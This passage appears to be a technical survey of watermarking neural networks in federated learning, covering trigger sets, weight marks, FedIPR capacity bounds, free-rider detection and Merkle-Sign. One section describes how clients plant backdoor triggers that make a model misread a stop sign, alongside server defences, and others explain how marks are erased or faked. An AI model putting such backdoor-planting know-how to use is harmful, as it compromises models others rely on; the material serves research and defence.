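| Abstract images with a pattern per class | 51 | 100 | 68 | 100 | 100 |

Pure-noise triggers, like those Liu and colleagues used, did about as well as guessing when the client didn't scale its update. Giving each class a common pattern helped a lot, which supports the reasoning behind the grid. None of these settings reduced the model's accuracy on its real task.

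A model can finish training with a strong watermark after many rounds without protection. On CIFAR-10, even the best unscaled mark, noise with patterns, left 23 to 28 of the 50 successive global models valuable (within five points of the final accuracy) but unprotected (below the 47% threshold). Any client could have kept one of those copies. With $\lambda = 10$, the mark passed the threshold between rounds three and five, and no valuable copy was unprotected. On MNIST, where the model gets good within a few rounds, two or three valuable copies were unprotected even at $\lambda = 20$. At $\lambda = 30$, training became unstable or failed.

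Sakhnovych thinks this is probably because the client makes only one pass over its triggers per round. In the first few rounds its own copy of the model hasn't learned them yet, so the scaling has little to enlarge. More local passes might help, but she didn't try them.

Scaling also enlarges everything else the client learned. With 20 equal clients and $\lambda = 10$, the marking client's update has a weight of 10 against 19 for all the others combined, or about a third of the total. At $\lambda = 20$ it has more than half. This does little harm if the client's data resembles everyone else's, but in the uneven setting each client had only two of the ten classes. On MNIST, scaling by 10 lowered final accuracy for all four kinds of trigger, by 1.6 to 16 points. At 20, average accuracy with pure-noise triggers was 65%, and the three runs varied so much that one had probably collapsed.

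Uneven data also slows training, which gives the model more time to learn the watermark. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, training took 1,000 rounds, and the model ended with 99% or 100% accuracy on every trigger set without any scaling. Scaling by 10 protected all the valuable early copies, but accuracy often dropped during training.

Once embedded, the marks held up fairly well. Removing 90% of the weights from the evenly trained CIFAR-10 models lowered accuracy by less than three points. This pruning left a server's noise-with-pattern mark at 46%, just under the threshold, and a client's at 74%. Pure-noise marks fell to about 35% for both server and client.

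### A watermark and an attack look the same

A client marks the model with the same method a saboteur would use. Both add specially labelled images to their training data, and both may enlarge their updates so that averaging doesn't erase the effect. Luo and Chow (2024), in *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning*, treat the two as one technique used for different purposes. Their example is a client whose "watermark" is a small pattern that makes the model read a stop sign as "Ahead Only" when the pattern is stuck on the sign.

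A model that mislabels pictures of pure noise isn't very dangerous, because people are unlikely to hold one up in front of a car. But a grid trigger is an ordinary photograph with noise in one place, and whoever holds the key could try the same noise on any other photograph. Yang and colleagues' change makes the mark easier to learn and probably also easier to abuse.

Luo and Chow tested this with twenty clients that trained together for 200 rounds. Each client stamped its own pattern on 10% of its images and relabelled them. Ten honest clients did this to watermark the model, and ten attackers did it to control the model's answers. On four image datasets, the honest clients' triggers worked 96% to 100% of the time, and the attackers' worked 95% to 99% of the time. Planting all these triggers also lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 88.1%.

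The experiments also covered honest clients who picked the same trigger by accident. In one case, two clients both used a white square in the corner, one with the label 1 and the other with the label 2. A model gives only one answer for each picture, so each picture with the square can match only one of the two clients' labels. With several such pairs, the honest clients' average success rate fell to between 49% and 68%, while the attackers' rate stayed above 94%.

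An average match rate of 49% could still support an ownership claim, since 49 matches out of 100 with ten classes would be extremely unlikely by chance. But the average could also mean that one client in each pair has nearly all the matches and the other has none. Luo and Chow give 95% as an example of a passing threshold, which neither client could reach if they split the matches evenly.

Their remedy, Sanitizer, cleans up at the server and requires no changes from the clients. In each round, the server takes each client's model and trains it to misclassify a small reserved set of ordinary images. The parts of the network whose weights change most tend to be the parts the backdoor uses, so the server copies the top 20% of them into a separate small network. On CIFAR-10, this small network classified only 14.6% of ordinary images correctly but still responded to 99.98% of the triggers.

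The server then searches this small network for the trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does, and resumes the search where it stopped in the next round. It also sets the suspicious parts of the client's model to zero before averaging. Searching the small network takes much less computation than searching the full model, and a round of server work took 28 seconds instead of 143.

After the last round, the server puts the marks back in a safer form. It trains the model to ignore each recovered trigger on ordinary images, and to give the client's chosen label only when the trigger appears on an artificial background that belongs to that client, such as a plain colour. Two clients that both use a white square as their trigger now have different backgrounds, so their marks no longer conflict.

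In Luo and Chow's tests of this method, the attackers' triggers succeeded 1.6% to 13.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The honest clients' marks worked at least 94% of the time, with or without collisions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.2%, slightly lower than with the backdoors left in. More uneven data weakened the protection somewhat, and in the most uneven test the triggers succeeded 17.9% of the time and accuracy was 77.2%. Luo and Chow tested only image classifiers.

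Sanitizer requires the server to read each client's model separately before averaging, which encryption prevents. The server also learns every client's trigger and hands out the backgrounds, so the clients have to trust it with the evidence of their ownership.

Waiting to clean the model until a client has decrypted the final version doesn't seem to work either. When Luo and Chow cleaned only the final model, the attackers' triggers still succeeded 98% of the time, while the honest marks worked only 21% of the time. They suspect that averaging blurs the individual triggers too much for the search to find them. For now, clients who encrypt their updates have to trust each other to be honest.

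### What a server can do without reading the model

Encryption is less of an obstacle to a weight watermark than to a trigger set. Training on triggers means passing images through the network's nonlinear layers, which is hard to do on encrypted weights. Reading a weight watermark takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers, which a server can do without decrypting the weights.

A simplified version shows how it could also write one. Let the target $t_j$ be $+1$ or $-1$ for each bit, let $X_j$ be the key row for that bit, and let the server repeat the step

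$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_j \left(t_j - X_j \cdot w\right) X_j$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The server knows everything here except $w$, and $w$ is never multiplied by itself, so the whole step is a weighted sum of encrypted numbers. With the weights $(0.2, -0.5, 0.1)$ and the key row $(1, 1, -1)$ from the earlier example, a target of $+1$ and a step size of 0.3 move the sum from $-0.4$ to $0.86$, and the bit flips from 0 to 1. The server never sees any of these numbers.

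Several published methods use more elaborate mathematics to put weight marks into encrypted federated models. They include *FedCrypt* (2024) and the method in *A White-Box Watermarking Modulation for Encrypted DNN in Homomorphic Federated Learning* (Lansari, Bellafqira and colleagues, 2024). In *FedHoeffCrypt* (2026), the server does the marking, for models that detect intrusions in networks of connected devices. So a client doesn't strictly have to do the embedding, though in practice it does for a trigger set. The server still needs someone with the decryption key to confirm that the bits are right.

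A server that can't read the updates can still leave one out, and a marking client's watermark would then fade from the model unnoticed. Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) also use a backdoor to address this problem under secure aggregation. A client plants a signal in its update and looks for it in the next global model. If the signal is there, the server included the update. Later training then erases the signal. The check depends on this forgetting, which a watermark has to survive.

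*Ciphertext-Native Watermarking for RLWE-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) provides a similar proof without changing the model's behaviour. The client hides a mark in the encrypted message, and the model's owner looks for it after decrypting the sum. Finding the mark shows that a client contributed to the sum, but it doesn't help identify a stolen copy of the model.

### A mark for each side

In many projects the server's operator also has a claim to the model, because it may have designed the network and paid for the computing. But Gu, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *FLClear* that a server could erase the clients' marks or present itself as the sole owner. If only one side has a mark, the other has to trust that side to be honest.

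Fang, Gai and Yu (2024), in *A Joint Client-Server Watermarking Framework for Federated Learning*, let both the clients and the server watermark the model. The clients embed watermarks in the weights during local training, and the server adds a trigger set. Each side can check its own watermark independently. To keep training for one goal from undoing training for the other, the framework uses continual learning, a family of methods for teaching a network something new without destroying what it has already learned.

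This gives both the clients and the server's operator evidence, but the clients' evidence is less useful. If a thief only offers access to the model over the internet, the clients can't check their marks and depend on the operator to start the case.

*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* reverses the roles, for a setting where neither side holds the whole network. Each client runs only the first layers on its own data and passes the intermediate results to the server, which runs the rest and computes the loss. A client therefore can't add a term to the loss, and the server can't change the clients' images. So the clients plant triggers, each with a private pattern and target label, and the server writes bits into the batch normalisation layers of its part. With the bits written as $b_i = \pm 1$ and $y_i$ as the sum read out for bit $i$, the server adds the penalty

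$$\sum_{i} \max(1 - b_i\, y_i,\ 0)$$

which drops to zero for any bit that already reads correctly by a margin of 1. Both marks were detectable more than 95% of the time in most settings, and neither interfered with the other. The p-value behind that figure is 0.03, though, so by that standard about one unrelated model in 33 would pass.

The second division of labour also suits encrypted training better than the first. Fang and colleagues' server trains on triggers, which a server that sees only encrypted weights can't do. Such a server can still write bits into the weights with steps like the one above, and the clients can plant triggers as Liu and colleagues' clients do. Nobody could then inspect the clients' triggers before they reach the model.

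## Many clients marking the same weights

In Liu and colleagues' method, one client controls the mark. If ten hospitals train a model together, each may want evidence that it can use without the other nine. *FedIPR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets every client embed its own bit string in the weights and its own trigger set, and check both alone. All the bit strings go into the same small group of weights, so they can conflict.

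Each client draws a random message and a random key matrix, keeps both secret, and adds a penalty to its local loss, as Uchida and colleagues did for a single owner. The main difference is that FedIPR puts the bits in the scale factors of the normalisation layers, which are learned numbers that multiply each channel (one of the parallel streams of features inside a network). Each channel has one factor, so there aren't many. The last three convolutional layers of AlexNet have 896, the last block of ResNet-18 has 2,048, and the last three layers of DistilBERT, a small language model, have 2,304.

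A bit stops adding to the penalty once it reads correctly by a set margin, as with the server's bits in split federated learning.

Averaging still divides each client's change by the number of clients, but every client starts each round from the current global model, and the penalty pushes again on any of that client's bits that are still wrong. The clients also interfere little with each other, because two random key rows with 896 entries are nearly perpendicular. A push that moves one client's sum by 1 typically moves another client's by only about 0.03.

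### When the clients' demands conflict

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clients that use the same key matrix. One wants to read the bits 010 and the other wants 101. The two strings differ in every position, so a model that matches all of one client's bits matches none of the other's.

Clients that draw their keys at random will practically never draw the same one, but different keys can also conflict when there are more bits than weights. Suppose the marks go into two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and three clients want one bit each. Their key rows are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Clients A and B both want a 1, which requires $w_1 \ge 0$ for A and $w_2 \ge 0$ for B. Client C wants a 0, which requires $w_1 + w_2 < 0$. No pair of weights meets all three conditions, though any two can be met together. The weights $(1, -2)$, for example, satisfy A and C.

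The three clients could have chosen eight combinations of bits, and weights exist that match all three bits in six of them. In the other two, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), weights can match at most two bits. If the clients pick their bits at random, the best weights match 11 bits in 12 on average.

### How many bits fit

FedIPR's main theorem covers the general case. Let $K$ clients embed $N$ bits each in $M$ channels, with keys whose rows are linearly independent wherever that is possible, as random rows almost always are. Then there are scale factors with a match rate $\eta$, the share of bits that read correctly, such that

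$$\eta = 1 \ \text{ if } KN \le M, \qquad \eta \ge \frac{KN + M}{2KN} \ \text{ if } KN > M$$

The first case is ordinary linear algebra. Require the sum for each bit to equal $+1$ or $-1$, whichever the message calls for. That makes $KN$ independent equations in $M$ unknowns, and with no more equations than unknowns there is always a solution. (Li and colleagues get there through Gordan's theorem, a result about systems of inequalities.)

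For the second case, choose any $M$ of the bits and solve for those exactly. The other $KN - M$ bits then come out at random, and about half of them will be right by luck. The expected number of correct bits is at least

$$M + \frac{KN - M}{2} = \frac{KN + M}{2}$$

and dividing by $KN$ gives the bound. With 10 clients, 100 bits each and 600 channels, the bound is $(1000 + 600)/2000 = 0.8$.

The proof in the appendix defines the match rate over all $KN$ bits together, averaged over random keys, so it does not guarantee 80% to each client. The main text of the paper treats the 80% as a per-client guarantee when it computes p-values. The construction in the proof could satisfy all 600 bits of six clients and match the other four clients' bits only at chance. The average would still be 80%, but four of the ten clients would have no evidence.

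The bound is also quite loose. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out exactly how often a set of random demands like these has a solution. For $n$ bits in $M$ weights, the probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \binom{n-1}{i}$$

For three bits in two weights, this gives 3/4, matching the six of eight combinations above. The probability stays close to 1 until $n$ approaches $2M$, and is exactly one half at $n = 2M$. In the example with 1,000 bits and 600 channels, it differs from 1 by less than one in a billion. So weights that satisfy all ten clients almost certainly exist, although the theorem guarantees only an average of 80%.

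Neither result means training will find those weights. No client knows the others' keys, so nobody can solve the equations directly. The scale factors must also work for the model's main task, a constraint the proof ignores by letting them take any value.

### What training achieves

The table gives FedIPR's results with ten clients whose mixes of image classes differed moderately. The clients trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The ratio is the clients' total number of watermark bits divided by the number of channels.

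| Network | Bits per client | Bits ÷ channels | Theorem's minimum (%) | Measured match rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50 | 0.56 | 100 | 99.8 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 1.12 | 94.8 | 99.6 |
| AlexNet | 150 | 1.67 | 79.9 | 94.2 |
| AlexNet | 200 | 2.23 | 72.4 | 87.1 |
| AlexNet | 300 | 3.35 | 64.9 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 200 | 0.98 | 100 | 99.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 300 | 1.46 | 84.1 | 97.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 400 | 1.95 | 75.6 | 80.9 |
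| ResNet-18 | 500 | 2.44 | 70.5 | 78.0 |

When the total number of bits is within capacity, nearly all of them are read correctly. The few errors probably come from training on the main task, which changes the same scale factors. Past capacity, the match rate declines gradually and stays above the theorem's minimum. The match rate also depends heavily on training. For ResNet-18 with 400 bits per client, Cover's formula gives a probability of about 94% that some weights satisfy all 4,000 bits, but training got only 81% of the bits right.

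Li and colleagues' lowest reported match rates for weight marks are 75% of 400 bits on CIFAR-10, 71% of 400 on CIFAR-100, and 75% and 76% of 1,000 on two text classification tasks. Long marks can tolerate many errors, so even the 71% rate has a p-value of about $10^{-17}$. This is strong evidence by most standards, but the p-value is about 200 times larger than Tekgul and colleagues' threshold of $2^{-64}$. It is also calculated for a client with the average match rate, so a client below the average would have weaker evidence.

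The weight marks reduce accuracy. With 20 clients and 100 bits each, AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.7% to 90.6%, and ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.5% to 74.3%. The ResNet-18 loss of 2.2 points is slightly more than the 2% maximum stated in the paper's text. Accuracy probably falls because the penalty confines the scale factors to a smaller region than training on the task alone would.

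Trigger sets didn't reach a capacity limit in these experiments. FedIPR's triggers are adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with small changes computed to make a classifier give a chosen label. With 5, 10 or 20 clients and 50 to 300 triggers each, the models gave the intended label on 97.6% to 99.9% of the triggers. In the largest setting, the network memorised 6,000 triggers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the networks having far more weights than their task needs. The triggers alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

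Adversarial images often fool networks other than the one they were made for, so an unmarked model could match far more triggers than it would by chance. Li and colleagues partly checked this by making new adversarial images from unrelated pictures and showing them to a CIFAR-10 model that had never trained on them. The model gave the intended label to between 9.3% and 11.2% of them, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Training the finished model on 200 such images lowered its accuracy by more than ten points. A rival can still try to compute a key that fits the model without changing it. *FedSOV* (2023) aims to prevent this kind of forgery with digital signatures.

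### Noise, missed rounds and removal attacks

Clients often add random noise to their updates. This is the usual way to get differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what an update can reveal about any one example, including whether it was in the client's data. Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to every client's model and found little loss in accuracy or in either kind of mark.

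The bits can survive because little noise remains after averaging. Averaging ten clients' models reduces the noise on each scale factor to about $0.003/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.001$. If the key entries have a typical size of 1, reading a bit from 896 channels adds up 896 such errors with random signs, which total about $0.001 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.03$. In a single round, the noise puts at risk only the bits that are correct by a margin smaller than that, and the clients can repair them in the next round.

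In the worst cases under noise, with ten clients and marks of 80 bits or 80 triggers each, 96.3% of the weight-mark bits matched on CIFAR-10 and 91.3% on CIFAR-100. For the triggers, the rates were 97.5% and 93.8%. Stronger noise severely reduced the models' accuracy. Li and colleagues report the size of the noise but not its privacy guarantee, so it is hard to say whether a hospital would consider noise of 0.003 enough.

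Missed rounds damaged triggers more than bits. According to Li and colleagues, accuracy and match rates stayed constant as long as more than a fifth of the ten clients took part in each round. But their worst cases include models that gave the intended answer on only 68.8% of the triggers on CIFAR-10 and 62.5% on CIFAR-100, while the weight marks still matched more than 96% of their bits. The p-values remained tiny ($3 \times 10^{-36}$ or less). A service that trains on millions of phones would typically use far fewer than one client in five per round, and these experiments don't cover that case.

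Putting the marks in normalisation layers made them harder to remove. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the marks in the scale factors still matched 100%, while those Li and colleagues put in the convolutional weights for comparison had deteriorated badly. Pruning gave a similar result. The triggers stayed above 90% through the fine-tuning and through pruning of up to 60% of the weights.

### Twenty-two clients or ten thousand

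Each client's watermark needs enough bits that an unrelated model is unlikely to match it by chance. Li and colleagues put the minimum at about 40 bits, all of which an unrelated model would match about once in a trillion tries. At one bit per channel, AlexNet's 896 channels have room for 22 clients, and ResNet-18's 2,048 have room for 51. If the probability of a chance match must be no more than $2^{-64}$, each client needs 64 bits and AlexNet has room for 14. Ten thousand clients with 40 bits each need 400,000 channels, about 446 times as many as AlexNet has.

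Longer marks with more errors don't get around this. If every client gets the theorem's minimum rate, its expected number of matches is

$$N \cdot \frac{KN + M}{2KN} = \frac{N}{2} + \frac{M}{2K}$$

An unrelated model matches $N/2$ bits on average, and the evidence of ownership is the number of matches above that. This surplus is $M/2K$ however long the mark is, while the standard deviation of the number of matches grows with $\sqrt{N}$. For ten clients in 896 channels, the surplus is about 45 bits. With 550-bit marks, the standard deviation is about 12, so the p-value is just under 0.0001. For this reason, Li and colleagues give 550 bits as the longest acceptable mark. They give $M/K$, about 90 bits, as the best length.

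Actual training does better than the guaranteed minimum, so the best length is probably somewhat greater. In the table above, ten clients with 150 bits each matched about 94%, which gives an average client a p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-32}$, compared with $8 \times 10^{-28}$ for a perfect match on 90 bits. The extra length helps a little with ten clients, but for a thousand clients in 896 channels the guaranteed surplus is less than half a bit each.

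Li and colleagues point out that models tend to grow along with the number of clients, and they leave marking at that scale to future work. A large language model could have enough channels, since 80 blocks, each with two normalisation layers of 8,192 channels, would give it about 1.3 million scale factors. But projects with ten thousand clients often run on phones, which need small models. *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* also starts from the observation that marks weaken as participants join, and has the whole group share one mark.

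### Clients that don't train

A client can join the project, receive the model every round and send back something that only looks like an update. Such free-riders get a valuable model without contributing data or computing time. The simplest free-riders build their updates from old copies of the model. More careful ones add random noise to the last global model so that their updates look new.

Private marks can expose free-riders. A client that trains with its penalty term embeds its bits in the model, which recycling old weights doesn't do. Li and colleagues tested this with 22 clients, one of which recycled old models and another of which added noise. The server tried each client's key in every round, with marks of 20, 40 and 60 bits. Within about 30 rounds, the honest clients' match rates were close to 100%, while the free-riders' stayed around 50%. Even the 20-bit mark separates them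 well, because an unrelated model matches all 20 bits only about once in a million tries.

The test requires the server to have every client's key, which FedIPR otherwise tells clients to keep secret. Anyone who has the keys can use them to remove the marks.

A free-rider could also fake the mark, because the penalty depends only on the weights and the key, not on training data. It could take the last global model, add a suitable combination of its own key rows to the scale factors, and send that back. This would put the bits in place in a fraction of a second. Li and colleagues tested only free-riders that didn't try this. Their marks can show that a client followed the marking procedure, but not that it trained on real data. Faking a trigger set takes more effort, since the free-rider has to train the network on the triggers.

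### Keeping the marks apart

One way to avoid conflicts is to give each client its own weights to mark. *RobWE* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) does this for personalised federated learning, in which clients share most of the network but each keeps its own final layers, called the head, to suit its own data. Each client writes its private mark into its head. The server never receives or averages the heads, so other clients' marks cannot interfere.

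The shared layers carry a different mark. The server generates one long bit string, cuts it into slices, and assigns each client a slice and a non-overlapping region of the shared layers to put it in. The slice serves as evidence that the client contributed to the shared layers.

Xu and colleagues compared this with FedIPR in a small network with only 128 channels. Ten clients, all present in every round, embedded 50, 100 or 150 bits each. These are the ranges of match rates for the clients' private marks:

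| Bits per client | RobWE (%) | FedIPR (%) | Theorem's minimum for FedIPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98–100 | 58–78 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 57–68 | 56.4 |
| 150 | 99–100 | 49–66 | 54.3 |

The lowest FedIPR rates for 50 and 150 bits are below the theorem's minimum. The theorem is about the average, so these rates don't contradict it, but they confirm that single clients can do much worse. With 50 bits, the best client matched 39, which has a p-value of about 0.00005. The worst matched 29, and an unrelated model would match at least that many about 16% of the time.

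Overfilling the channels can also ruin the model. Xu and colleagues also tested 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. If all 100 mark the same 128 channels with 150 bits each, that makes 15,000 bits, more than a hundred times the capacity. In one CIFAR-10 setting, where both methods started from about 68% accuracy without marks, FedIPR's model fell to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. RobWE's fell by about one point, to 67.7%, and its largest accuracy loss in any setting was 5.7 points. This test is much harsher than any in the FedIPR paper, where the marks never exceeded capacity by nearly as much.

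RobWE's private marks stayed readable when pruning removed up to 70% of the parameters, and their match rate was still above 75% after a thief fine-tuned the model for 25 rounds. A 75% match is good evidence for a 150-bit mark, with a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, but for a 50-bit mark the p-value is about 1 in 6,500.

The server also checks for clients that tamper with their slices, which a client planning to leak the model has a reason to do because wrong bits weaken the shared mark. Before averaging, the server reads each client's slice and compares its match rate with those of clients that have embedded theirs equally often. When 20% or 40% of the clients flipped some of their bits, the server caught at least 90% of them and wrongly accused at most 5% of the honest ones. The server has to read individual updates, so the check doesn't work under secure aggregation, and the clients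 have to trust the server. Xu and colleagues leave an untrusted server to future work.

Putting a client's private mark in the head limits what that client can prove. If another client leaks its personalised model, the leaked copy contains the leaker's head and none of the other clients' private marks. A thief who wants only the shared layers can discard the head and train a new one. The other clients can then rely only on their slices of a mark that the server designed.

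*Training-Verifiable and Ownership-Protected Neural Networks* (Deng, 2026) applies the same idea to an ordinary global model. Each client gets its own segments of the network's layers and embeds its mark only there. In Deng's experiments, this prevented conflicts between clients without lowering the model's accuracy.

Fixed segments make the outcome more predictable, because no client's bits can displace another's, but they don't add capacity. If 22 clients split 896 channels evenly, each still gets 40. Under plain averaging, the other clients' ordinary training also keeps changing the weights in a client's segment, and now only that client's training counteracts the changes.

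### Pictures instead of bits

FLClear, by Gu and colleagues, uses the whole network rather than a small set of scale factors. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of scores, one for each class. FLClear uses the same weights to build a second network that runs in the opposite direction, from a list of numbers to a picture. A linear layer computes $y = xW^{T} + b$, and its reversed version computes $(y - b)W$. Convolutional layers are reversed in a similar way.

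Each client picks a secret list of numbers, with one entry per class, and a picture such as a logo. It trains the weights so that the forward network classifies images as usual and the reversed network draws the logo when given the secret list. It also trains on many noisy copies of the list so that only those close to the original produce the logo. This makes it harder to find a working list by trial and error. To check the mark, the client runs the reversed network on the secret list and compares the result with the logo, either by eye or with a similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures.

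With 10 to 50 clients, the similarity score stayed above 0.9 on most of the four image datasets. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.91 with 10 clients to 0.88 with 50. The marks reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. They survived pruning of up to 60% of the weights and 30 rounds of fine-tuning, but pruning 80% sharply lowered both the similarity score and accuracy.

Gu and colleagues argue that the marks don't collide because the clients' secret lists are very different, and they show this difference for 20 lists. But the lists are short when there are few classes. With ten classes and 50 clients, about two of the 1,225 pairs of lists would by chance have a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means that two lists point in the same direction). The reversed network would then have to produce different logos from nearly the same input. The results with 50 clients suggest that such pairs are not a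 serious problem at that size.

To measure capacity, Gu and colleagues replaced the logos with random patterns of black and white squares, one bit per square. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture holds 784 bits, and a 32-by-32 colour picture holds 3,072 because each of its three colour channels carries its own pattern. Between 0.65% and 2.44% of the bits came out wrong. Either picture holds far more than the 40 bits a FedIPR client needs, but the experiment doesn't show how many clients could each embed a full pattern in the same network.

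Unlike logos, the random patterns also give a p-value. If a client draws its bits at random in advance, an unrelated network matches each one with probability 1/2, as in a coin flip, so the probability of matching 99% of 784 bits by luck is below $10^{-200}$. With a logo, it is hard to calculate how often an unrelated network would reach a similarity score of, for example, 0.9.

Like any weight watermark, FLClear needs the suspect model's parameters. The client must also keep the normalisation statistics of its reversed network, because the picture doesn't come out properly without them. Training takes more rounds to converge, and each round took 1.7 to 5.3 seconds longer in the experiments. The method currently works only for networks that take images as input.

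## Proving ownership when the co-owners are also rivals

A client with its own mark, as in FedIPR, can claim ownership without asking anyone else. But the clients of a federated project may also compete with one another, as hospitals do for patients and funding. A rival might pose as another client, sell the model, or learn another client's key and use it to erase that client's mark. Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, designed a scheme called Merkle-Sign for this situation. It has to meet four requirements on top of the usual ones:

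1. Each co-owner can prove its claim alone, without the other co-owners or the server.
2. No co-owner can pass itself off as another.
3. If somebody destroys one co-owner's mark, the others can help it restore its proof.
4. If a participant sells the model, the honest parties can identify it. (Merkle-Sign does this by giving each participant a slightly different copy.)

### Losing a mark by using it

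Proving ownership normally means revealing the key, and anyone who has seen a trigger set can remove the watermark by retraining the model. Weight watermarks have the same weakness, since a thief who has seen the key can train the model in the direction opposite to the embedding. Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks*, call this a spoil attack.

A trusted notary could keep the key secret, but only people who recognise the notary would accept its verdict, and an attacker who compromises the notary endangers every claim. Li, Wang and Liew prefer a network of volunteers who check each claim and vote. But every volunteer then sees the key, and any of them could be working for the thief.

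In the formal version of the attack, the thief receives the marked model, the key and the checking procedure, and wins by producing a model that fails the check while losing no more than a set amount of accuracy. This is much easier than the removal attacks in most evaluations, where the thief doesn't have the key. In 2021 Li, Wang and Liew considered almost all existing schemes vulnerable and did not know whether a provably secure one could exist.

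The spare marks that Adi and colleagues suggested for a single owner only postpone the problem. Each spare uses some of the network's capacity, and a thief who watches every claim can erase the marks one by one. The owner can then still show that it registered a key, but nothing in the stolen model matches it. In a federated project, other participants' marks may still be in the model.

### A Merkle tree for four hospitals

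Merkle-Sign links the co-owners' keys with a Merkle tree, a structure built from a hash function. A hash function $H$ turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find two files with the same string. Publishing a key's hash therefore commits its owner to that key without revealing it.

Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D have the keys $k_A$, $k_B$, $k_C$ and $k_D$. They hash each key, then hash the results in pairs until one string is left:

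$$h_A = H(k_A), \quad h_B = H(k_B), \quad h_C = H(k_C), \quad h_D = H(k_D)$$

$$h_{AB} = H(h_A \,\|\, h_B), \qquad h_{CD} = H(h_C \,\|\, h_D), \qquad r = H(h_{AB} \,\|\, h_{CD})$$

The sign $\|$ means writing one string after the other. The hospitals publish only the last string, $r$, called the root, with a date.

To show later that its key was part of the tree, B reveals $k_B$ and the two strings $h_A$ and $h_{CD}$. Anyone can then compute $h_B$ from $k_B$, $h_{AB}$ from $h_A$ and $h_B$, and the root from $h_{AB}$ and $h_{CD}$. If the result equals the published $r$, B's key was in the tree on that date. B does not reveal any other hospital's key.

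If the hospitals had hashed all four keys as one long string, B would have needed everyone's keys for its proof. If they had published a separate hash for each key, the public record would grow with the number of participants. With a tree, the record is always one string, and the proof needs only two extra strings for four participants, ten for a thousand and twenty for a million.

### From registration to recovery

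Merkle-Sign relies on an aggregator, a server that averages the participants' updates and embeds all the watermarks. Before training, each participant generates a key and sends it to the aggregator with a signed hash of that key. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private signing key can produce, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The aggregator also generates its own key and a secret tracing key for each participant.

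In each round the aggregator makes a separate copy of the model for each participant, embeds its own key and that participant's tracing key, and publishes a dated root for them. The participants train their copies and send back updates. The aggregator averages these into a clean model, which it never sends out unmarked.

After the last round, the aggregator embeds its own key and every participant's key in the final model. It builds a hash tree from all the keys, the procedures for checking them and a description of the network. It then publishes the signed and dated root. Each participant receives the hashes that link its key to the root, so it can confirm that the aggregator included its key.

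To claim ownership, B reveals its key, its checking procedure and those strings. The volunteers check that these together produce the published root, and that the key detects a mark in the suspect model. Hospital C can't pose as B, because it would have to find a key that matches the hash B signed.

Suppose a thief has watched all of B's claims and erased all of B's marks. B can still show that its key leads to the root, but that doesn't connect B to the stolen model. So B asks A to make a claim. A's key detects a mark in the model and leads to the same root, which shows that the model is the one the hospitals registered and that B was a registered co-owner before its release.

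Helping B exposes one of A's keys, and the thief can then erase that mark too, so each participant needs several keys. A may also refuse to help a rival. B could then ask any other co-owner under the same root, or the aggregator, whose key is also in the tree.

The aggregator is the design's weak point. It holds every participant's key, so it could erase all the marks, and it has to be able to read the model. In an alternative version without an aggregator, the participants pass the model along a chain, each embeds its own keys while training, and the last one builds the tree. The network then needs room for a new mark at every step. Li, Wang and Liew also point out that participants could embed their own marks under ordinary averaging if the marks survived it. FedIPR's marks survive averaging as long as they don't exceed the network's capacity.

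### Whether erasing one mark damages the others

Recovery works only if A's mark is still there after the thief has erased B's. Li, Wang and Liew compared five kinds of watermark in ResNet-50, an image classifier. One, a simplified form of Uchida and colleagues' method, overwrites 20 weights with chosen numbers. MTL-Sign, an earlier method by two of the three authors, adds a small classifier that uses the network's internal outputs to recognise the owner's secret images. The other three use triggers: random noise, stamps with extreme pixel values, and images from a generator that the authors designed for Merkle-Sign.

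To build the generator, the participants first train an autoencoder together, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and then reconstructs the images from them. The aggregator converts each key into such numbers and uses the second half of the network to generate a trigger from them.

The table gives the number of marks that fit into the network on CIFAR-10, the time to embed or erase one, and the share of marks that still worked after the erasure of one:

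| Watermark | Marks that fit | Embedding (ms) | Erasing (ms) | Still working, 50 participants (%) | Still working, 200 participants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten weights | 10,000 or more | 21 | 21 | 100 | 100 |
| MTL-Sign | 10,000 or more | 617 | 750 | 85 | 73 |
| Random noise | 612 | 262 | 312 | 61 | 59 |
| Extreme stamps | 773 | 269 | 320 | 68 | 64 |
| Generated triggers | 600 | 253 | 303 | 100 | 99 |

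Anyone who knows the key can erase any of these marks in less than a second, but the damage to other participants' marks depends on the type of trigger. Random-noise triggers all resemble one another, so retraining the network on one participant's triggers also changes its answers to many of the others'. Generated-image triggers are more varied, and erasing one participant's set left nearly all the others intact.

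The capacity figures are generous because they allow the network's error rate to double, which on CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy from 91.5% to 83%. With 50 to 200 participants, accuracy fell by at most 3.1%. Small networks can hold far fewer marks. A five-layer network held between 7 and 90 on the same dataset, depending on the method.

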